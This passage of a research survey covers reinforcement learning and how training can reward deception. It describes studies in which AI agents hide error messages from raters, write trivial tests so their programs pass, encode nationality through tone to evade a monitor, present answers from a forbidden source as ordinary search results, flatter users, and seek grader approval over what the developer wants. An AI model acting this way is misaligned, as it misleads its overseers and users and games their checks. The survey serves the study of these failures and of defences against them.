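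### How much a run can teach

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts a limit on what a policy gradient can learn from one score. The update is the advantage multiplied by $\nabla \ln \pi(\tau)$. The second factor depends only on what the model did, so everything the update contains about the unknown reward function $R$ has to come through the advantage:

$$I(\text{update};\, R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

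Here $I$ is the information that the update gives about $R$, and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, however long the run. It provides less when the result is easy to predict. For example, if the agent succeeds 5% of the time, each run provides 0.29 bits on average.

Written text has an entropy of very roughly one bit per token for a language model. This allows a rough comparison for a run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens:

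| Feedback | Information, at most or roughly |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, when 5% of runs succeed | 0.29 bits |
| Pass or fail, when half of runs succeed | 1 bit |
| Which one of the 64 turns contained the mistake | 6 bits |
| An error message of 20 tokens | 20 bits |
| An expert's complete run to imitate | 131,000 bits |

In self-distillation, the teacher calculates a target for every token from the model, the run and the feedback. These targets cannot contain more new information about the task than the feedback did, even though they are as numerous as the targets from an expert's run. A 20-token error message still provides only about 20 bits. The teacher uses what the model has already learned to work out which tokens those bits concern.

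By the same reasoning, HCAPO and VETTA reduce noise but add no new results, because they divide up the results of runs that have already happened. ProVer's 16 extra endings provide up to 16 more bits of information about a point in the run where they are likely to be useful.

Thinking Machines' experiments fit this account. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, which gave at most 320,000 bits of feedback. Training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training the whole model. For the longest pass-or-fail tasks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information from feedback below one bit per million generated tokens. The paper warns that such numbers are upper limits on learning, not measurements of it.

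Some bits of feedback are more useful than others, which a count of bits does not show. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that RL can visibly improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which ordinary training on text almost never does. It argues that this is because the single bit RL gets from a run is entirely about success, while most of the bits in an expert's run concern incidental choices of words. It adds that training a model to imitate its own successful runs works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a target for every token. This would also explain why RL needs a capable model to start from, since a few relevant bits can adjust a skill the model nearly has but can't teach it a language.

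### Short tasks, small models and repaired mistakes

Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks far shorter than the ones that motivate the research. A WebShop run takes six to eight steps, for example, while a programming session can take several hundred tool calls. ALFWorld and WebShop are also simulators, which a trainer can reset at will.

Differences between experimental set-ups can be larger than the gains from better credit assignment. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, plain GRPO with a newer model of 4 billion weights reached 93.8% on ALFWorld, more than HCAPO reached without smoothing on an older model of 7 billion. On WebShop, the same GRPO baseline scored 45.7%, about 20 points below the GRPO score that Tan and colleagues quoted. Ranking methods across papers therefore means little. Comparisons within a paper are better, but Tan and colleagues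 took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier publications, as Chen and colleagues did for ALFWorld and WebShop. Wang and colleagues reran their main competitors with the same number of runs, and Jung and colleagues also matched the extra runs.

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent succeeds. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's next action in the same situations before and after GRPO training. They used FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, where they could calculate the exact value of every move, and a programming task, where they could test the code after each turn.

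| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a mistake, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a mistake, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training made the model better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve its typical action. During training on the programming task, the final reward rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

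Part of this probably comes from the reward rather than from how GRPO divides it. If slow and quick successes get the same reward, a mistake that the agent can repair in time doesn't lower the reward, so even a perfect estimate of its advantage would be close to zero. Training this way does little to discourage such mistakes, which is a problem when the action is an irreversible bank transfer.

More precise credit helped in FrozenLake, where both exact rewards for each move and GiGPO kept performance steadier when turns were few. But FrozenLake is a favourable case because its runs keep crossing the same squares. On BFCL, a test of tool use that has no exact measure of each step, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues got more consistent gains by varying the number of turns allowed during training, so that in some runs a wasted turn was more likely to cause failure.

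## Raters who see only part of what happened, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually assumes that the person giving feedback knows what the model did. That assumption is reasonable for a two-second clip of a simulated robot, but an agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user only a short log. If the log leaves out a failure, the user may reward the agent for hiding it.

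Lang and colleagues worked out what a system learns from such ratings. In their model, the agent sees the full state at every step, while the rater sees only observations, such as the lines of a log. Given observations $o$, the rater believes with probability $B(\tau' \mid o)$ that trajectory $\tau'$ produced them. The rater chooses between two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the average return under these beliefs in place of the actual return.

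If each trajectory $\tau$ always produces the same log $o(\tau)$, the return that the rater perceives is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

A trainer who ignores the rater's partial view and fits an ordinary reward model to unlimited comparisons will recover $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of the true return $G$. RL then maximizes the average perceived return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which selects the policy whose runs look best to the rater. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons. Even ideal comparisons no longer guarantee finding the best policy, as they do when the rater sees everything.

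The rater can be wrong about a run in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

### The hidden error message

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA is worth -5. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the installation command, which discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way carries a further penalty, which we can set at 1.

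If the log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. If the rater considers these equally likely, the perceived return is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$ in both cases.

| Run | What the log shows | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
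| Installs the driver, fails at CUDA, hides the error | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| Installs the driver, fails at CUDA, logs the error | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Installs both | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three sensible policies have these averages:

| Policy | True average return | Perceived average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
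| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although the rater dislikes hidden errors more than visible ones. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when only the driver appears in the log. The perceived return of that log is $1 - 6p_H$, compared with −4 for a visible failure, so hiding a failure raises the perceived return whenever $p_H$ is below $5/6$.

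A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and earn 1. Trying CUDA openly earns −2.5 on average. If the rater is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure, stopping has a perceived return of −4.4, while the open attempt's is still −2.5. The agent learns to try CUDA, even though it is a bad bet, because the resulting log shows that it isn't hiding anything.

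Stopping cannot be the winning policy, whatever the rater believes, if CUDA has any chance of success, because a hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them by comparing a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy, here the truly best one, $\pi^*$. The average errors over a policy's runs are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, and its true average return is $J(\pi)$.

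*Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better than the reference and leads the rater to overestimate it more:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

*Overjustification* means that the policy reduces the rater's underestimation at the cost of a lower true return:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$$

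When CUDA succeeds half the time and $p_H$ is 0.5, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater's agent shows overjustification, because it gives up 3.5 of true return to remove an underestimation of 5.4. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a one-hour meeting proving how much she worked last week, when taking fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

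Their theorem says that if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks best to the rater, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the rater chooses by the formula above, and that training finds the policy with the highest perceived return. The proof follows from subtracting the two errors:

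$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The selected policy has a lower $J$ than the best policy but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation must be lower.

The theorem doesn't quantify the lost return. Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive, but it does depend on the rater staying wrong about the policy. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would treat silence after the driver as a failure, and hiding errors would no longer help the agent. Lang and colleagues show that perceived and true average returns agree if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, but they call this case unrealistic.

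Both failures can occur in the same task. In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success earns a reward of 5 and failure a reward of −1. A quiet installation logs only errors, so success looks the same as not trying. A verbose installation also logs success, but the long log annoys the rater, which lowers the reward by 1. If half of all attempts succeed, the best policy is to try quietly. Training never selects this policy, because skipping NumPy produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure. The agent learns to skip the installation if the rater thinks silence means success more than 30% of the time, and to use the verbose installation if the figure is below 30%.

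### Correcting for the rater's belief

A trainer who knows what the rater believes can do better, by looking for a return function that explains the choices *given* those beliefs. Unlimited comparisons then reveal, up to a constant, the average return that the rater assigns to each log. Another return function $\tilde G$ fits the choices equally well if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a set of changes to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every log. The changes must also be possible to produce by changing the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

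In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Both runs are worth 11, but if the rater thinks them equally likely, every choice the rater makes would fit just as well with returns of 111 with error messages off and −89 with them on, which also average 11. This ambiguity is harmful because an agent trained on those returns would always switch error messages off.

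The NumPy example leaves no ambiguity about the returns, even though one log is unclear. That log could mean that the agent stopped after installing Python or that it quietly installed NumPy. The rater can recognise the three other runs, in which the agent installs Python and fails at NumPy, fails at NumPy without Python, or does nothing. The first return minus the second plus the third gives the return for installing Python and stopping. The trainer can then use that return and the average for the unclear log to calculate the return for quietly installing NumPy.

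Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's belief found it in three settings, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the return was still ambiguous in that setting.

Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify because they differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed belief causes at most a small error in the inferred return, but only when there is no ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats ordinary RLHF as a case where the trainer assumes the rater's beliefs are correct. The paper's guarantee of recovering the return fails if the trainer's model cannot represent what the rater believes.

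### People who check answers in a hurry

Raters can also miss something important because they don't have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, people had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

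For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
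|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. After the models were trained, people still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote, and were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model got more answers right and its wrong answers misled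 people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, although it could still learn to sound correct.

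Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, and gave both the model and its judge the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut off.

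The human error rates are still real measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But on the question-answering task, they show what can happen when the reward cannot depend on the truth, an extreme case of partial observation, so they are weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed judges. The programming result is more useful because rewarding a few simple tests is a realistic shortcut.

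Later experiments found similar effects in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including vague qualifiers and unverified claims.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could answer questions by searching or by using a forbidden source of correct answers. Training three small models only on whether their answers were correct raised their use of the forbidden source from under 1% to more than 99%. The models sometimes presented what they found there as the result of an ordinary search. The reward scored the answers accurately but did not depend on how the agent got them.

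However, training on outcomes does not always increase deception. In a role-playing task where an agent could admit a mistake or cover it up, Li and colleagues found that the rate of deception rose after training in one of the three models and fell in the other two.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

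The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such answers. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no test of the ratings' separate effect. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but they have not been shown to be the sole cause.

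OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such trials is thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used in training, and those ratings can't reveal that users approve of the wrong things. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials went well.

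OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can read the whole answer before rating it, but can't yet see what will happen if they follow the advice.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A rating given too early is also a case of partial observation, because the rater hasn't yet seen what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot saw the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. If the customer bought a product without a required feature, such as an 8K screen, the true value of the conversation was −1. Buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid,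 so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 was worth 0.8.

A large language model played the customers and compared conversations, and the researchers trained smaller models on its preferences. When the simulated customers gave feedback right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

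Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), collects feedback later. The simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, and the customer then rates the conversation knowing that result. With this training, satisfaction and true value rose together.

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the chatbots before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

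| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the chatbots only by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

An obvious objection is that the simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that its errors, unlike the customer's expectations, need not depend on what the chatbot said. Let $U(s)$ be the value of what follows from a situation $s$. Immediate feedback reflects the customer's expectation, and hindsight feedback reflects the simulation's:

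$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)]$$

Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the customer believes when the conversation leaves them in state of mind $z$, and $P^W$ is what the simulation predicts. A lie can change $b$ and what the customer buys, but it cannot change $P^W$ if the trainer keeps the conversation out of the simulation's prompt.

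Suppose no product has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot scores 0, because the customer buys nothing. A chatbot that lies makes the customer expect a value of 1, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. If the simulation wrongly reports 8K resolution 20% of the time, lying scores $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$ on average, still less than honesty. Lying would score higher only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

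This argument is weaker when the errors follow a pattern. If the simulation always wrongly lists one brand as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can score higher by steering customers to that brand, even though it can't influence the simulation. More training would reinforce this mistake. A simulation of a purchase only has to get a few facts about a product right, and a trainer can check those facts. A prediction of what happens to someone who quits a job would be much harder to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of events.

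## Limiting what gets credit, to prevent unwanted behaviour, 2025 to 2026

Better credit assignment helps a system learn whatever the reward favours, including ways of cheating that take several steps. Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that its program passes. Very simple tests are still correct, and they are easier to pass:

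| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Too simple | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The extra 0.3 arrives one step after the decision that produced it. A learner that handles delay badly might credit the program and take longer to discover that bad tests increase its reward. An accurate value network would correctly credit the tests, so the agent would learn to cheat sooner.

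Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which no single step is enough to produce the high return. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, stops later rewards from strengthening earlier steps.

### Approval in place of later reward

In state $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a$ with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward, $r(s_i, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{i+1})]$. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

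$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the example, both kinds of test earn 1 point immediately, so the agent has no incentive to write the simple ones. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, the agent has an incentive to write the more thorough ones.

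In 2008, TAMER also ignored the approval that later moves might earn. Knox and Stone did this to make learning easier, whereas Farquhar and colleagues do it to restrict what the agent can learn. A MONA agent can still learn a multi-step plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

The overseer therefore has to approve of the tests based on a prediction of how the program will do. If the overseer waited for the result, the first step would get credit for the later reward. The same problem rules out process rewards calculated from sampled endings, such as Math-Shepherd's.

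Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. The methods differed only in whether a later reward could be credited to an earlier step.

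One environment was the programming task above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that RL had something to improve. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so they were trivial to pass. It earned a high reward in training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the good tests.

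In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The agent trained with ordinary RL scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalized it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the agent described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned of very little disposable income. The correct decisions in the data were to accept the Welsh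 applicant and reject the English one.

Changing the nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without knowing nationality.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before RL, and that this shaped what it explored.

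The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the run ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the box that had blocked the camera. This earned a higher total reward if it took fewer than 100 additional steps. A MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents that took enough future steps into account learned to block the camera.

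### When the overseer lacks foresight

Farquhar and colleagues used the grid to measure how much MONA depends on good approval. They calculated the ideal approval from a policy that did the task properly, then added noise to the approval. An agent that considered only the current step did the task when the approval was accurate. As the approval got noisier, the agent needed to consider more future steps to succeed, but when it considered too many, it blocked the camera.

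Even with a lot of noise, some number of steps avoided both failures. That is encouraging, but the researchers could see the whole grid. Someone who cannot detect the hacking would have trouble telling when the agent had started to look too far ahead.

Even a careful overseer may disapprove of a good plan. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it, because people did not foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers should first improve monitoring, and reserve MONA for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

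Their advice seems to conflict with RLHS, Liang and colleagues' method, which improved a shopping chatbot by showing customers simulated results before they rated it. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with loans. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality again, because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone.

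The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues' argument requires the trainer to keep the chatbot's words out of the simulation, whereas the frozen decision maker had to read the agent's words, which let the agent influence it. A simulated result is safer feedback when the agent cannot affect the simulation, but many tasks consist of producing something that a later step will use, so the simulation has to include the agent's output.

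MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An overseer can try to prevent this by making the steps short enough to judge.

### Credit for whatever came along

If the result was good, a policy gradient strengthens everything the model wrote in that step. The effects on irrelevant choices average out over many runs, as with the second choice in the two-choice task. But a feature that regularly accompanies rewarded actions is strengthened even if it didn't help earn the reward.

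*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum over the answers in a GRPO group. Let $\hat A_i$ be the advantage of answer $i$, and let $k_i$ be how much strengthening that answer also strengthens some preference of the model. A single small update changes the preference in proportion to

$$\sum_i \hat A_i\, k_i$$

Suppose two answers have advantages of +1 and −1, and $k$ values of 0.03 and 0.01. The preference grows in proportion to the difference between the $k$ values, 0.02, even if neither answer mentions it. If the $k$ values were equal, the preference would not change.

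A model can pick up a hidden trait of its judge in this way, even though it receives only scores from the judge. In the paper's experiments, the trait accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on training. But a small effect in the same direction can accumulate over many updates, and this training lasted 80 steps.

A model's written reasoning accompanies its actions, so a penalty for taking shortcuts can change the reasoning too. If the trainer penalizes every shortcut that the model discusses in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Only the second option keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. The incentive is the same as in deceptive inflation, where an agent gains by hiding an error from its rater. If the model stopped writing about the shortcut but still took it, a developer who read only the reasoning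 would overestimate how well the penalty worked.

### Which habits training favours

If credit goes to any trait that accompanies success, it would help to know beforehand which traits will spread. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues proposed a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several RL pipelines. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

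*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simpler formula, borrowed from population genetics, that shows how such a pressure works. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, and its rewards are on average $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Advantages in a GRPO group average zero, so the behaviour has a mean advantage of $(1-p)g$ and the alternatives have one of $-pg$. Each type of run gains or loses strength in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage. That gives $+p(1-p)g$ for the behaviour and $-p(1-p)g$ for the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore change at the rate

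$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 for a behaviour found in 1% of runs and 0.25 for one found in 50%, so a rare behaviour grows very slowly at first. With the same reward advantage, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. A developer who measures a habit before RL can therefore estimate how far it will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* fitted the constant to a single training run and used the formula to predict changes in other behaviours. The predictions were more accurate when they used both the starting frequency and the reward advantage.

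The formula treats all the training as one task. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explains the reason with a toy model. In each environment, the learner can use either a local skill that works only there or a general habit of thinking about the grader. If all 100,000 training runs take place in one environment, the local skill can get all the practice. If the runs are split evenly across 100 environments, each local skill gets at most 1,000 runs, while a habit that transfers perfectly can still benefit from all 100,000.

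In this model, a habit of thinking about the grader comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if the habit is very rare at the start, provided that it earns more reward on average than the local skills do and transfers at least as well. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the model assumes, for example, that improving a local skill never helps a reward-seeker. Variety should also favour other general skills. One reader pointed out that arithmetic transfers well too and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

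### Models that follow the grader

The best evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A good score doesn't show whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its user, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader would reward something different from what the user wanted.

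They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{developer wants it})$$

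If the copies used comprehensions in 70% and 20% of cases, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Reading about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but both copies read about them, so this effect should largely cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. The gap grew from early to late versions, whether the grader disagreed with the developer or with the user. When the disagreement in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap stayed near zero.

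Two further tests measured honesty. In the first, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The late version's honesty depended more heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion than the early version's did. The second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to regulators, gave the same result.

To check the measure, they applied it to models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its rewards, which raised the model's gap from 33 to 86 points. The measure also identified which authority each of three other models had been trained to flatter, at least on short programming tasks.

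A December 2026 attempt to reproduce the finding on Olmo 3, an open language model, failed. The original result came from a single RL run, so it remains unclear whether reward-seeking is a general result of RL or depends on something about o3's training, such as its length or the variety of its tasks.

Olmo also shows why a model's statements are a poor substitute for such a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-weight versions that were identical except that the later one had about three more weeks of RL. The later version said roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. This increase doesn't establish that it was acting to please the grader, because a model can notice a test without doing so. A model can also act to please the grader without saying so, and counting its statements would miss this.

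### Sending credit to weights that can be removed

Developers usually penalize a hack once they have noticed it, as Cursor did with invalid tool calls. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that works well early in training may later fail to detect hacks, because penalizing the hacks it catches favours those it misses. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), limits which parts of the network receive credit, whereas MONA limits credit over time.

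In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new weights, RETAIN and FORGET. If a monitor flags a run as a hack, only FORGET learns from it; otherwise both sets do. After training, the developer deletes FORGET.

A hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so hiding it from the monitor earns no extra reward. GRAFT also doubles FORGET's update on flagged runs to make up for the update that RETAIN misses. Without the doubling, training would strengthen detected hacks less than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a penalty.

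GRAFT also changes GRPO's baseline. Suppose a group has a flagged hack that earned a reward of 1 and three unflagged answers that earned 1, 0 and 0. With the usual average of 0.5, the unflagged answers get +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 before division by the standard deviation, so RETAIN learns more from failure than from success. GRAFT averages only the unflagged rewards, so the same answers get +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which sum to zero.

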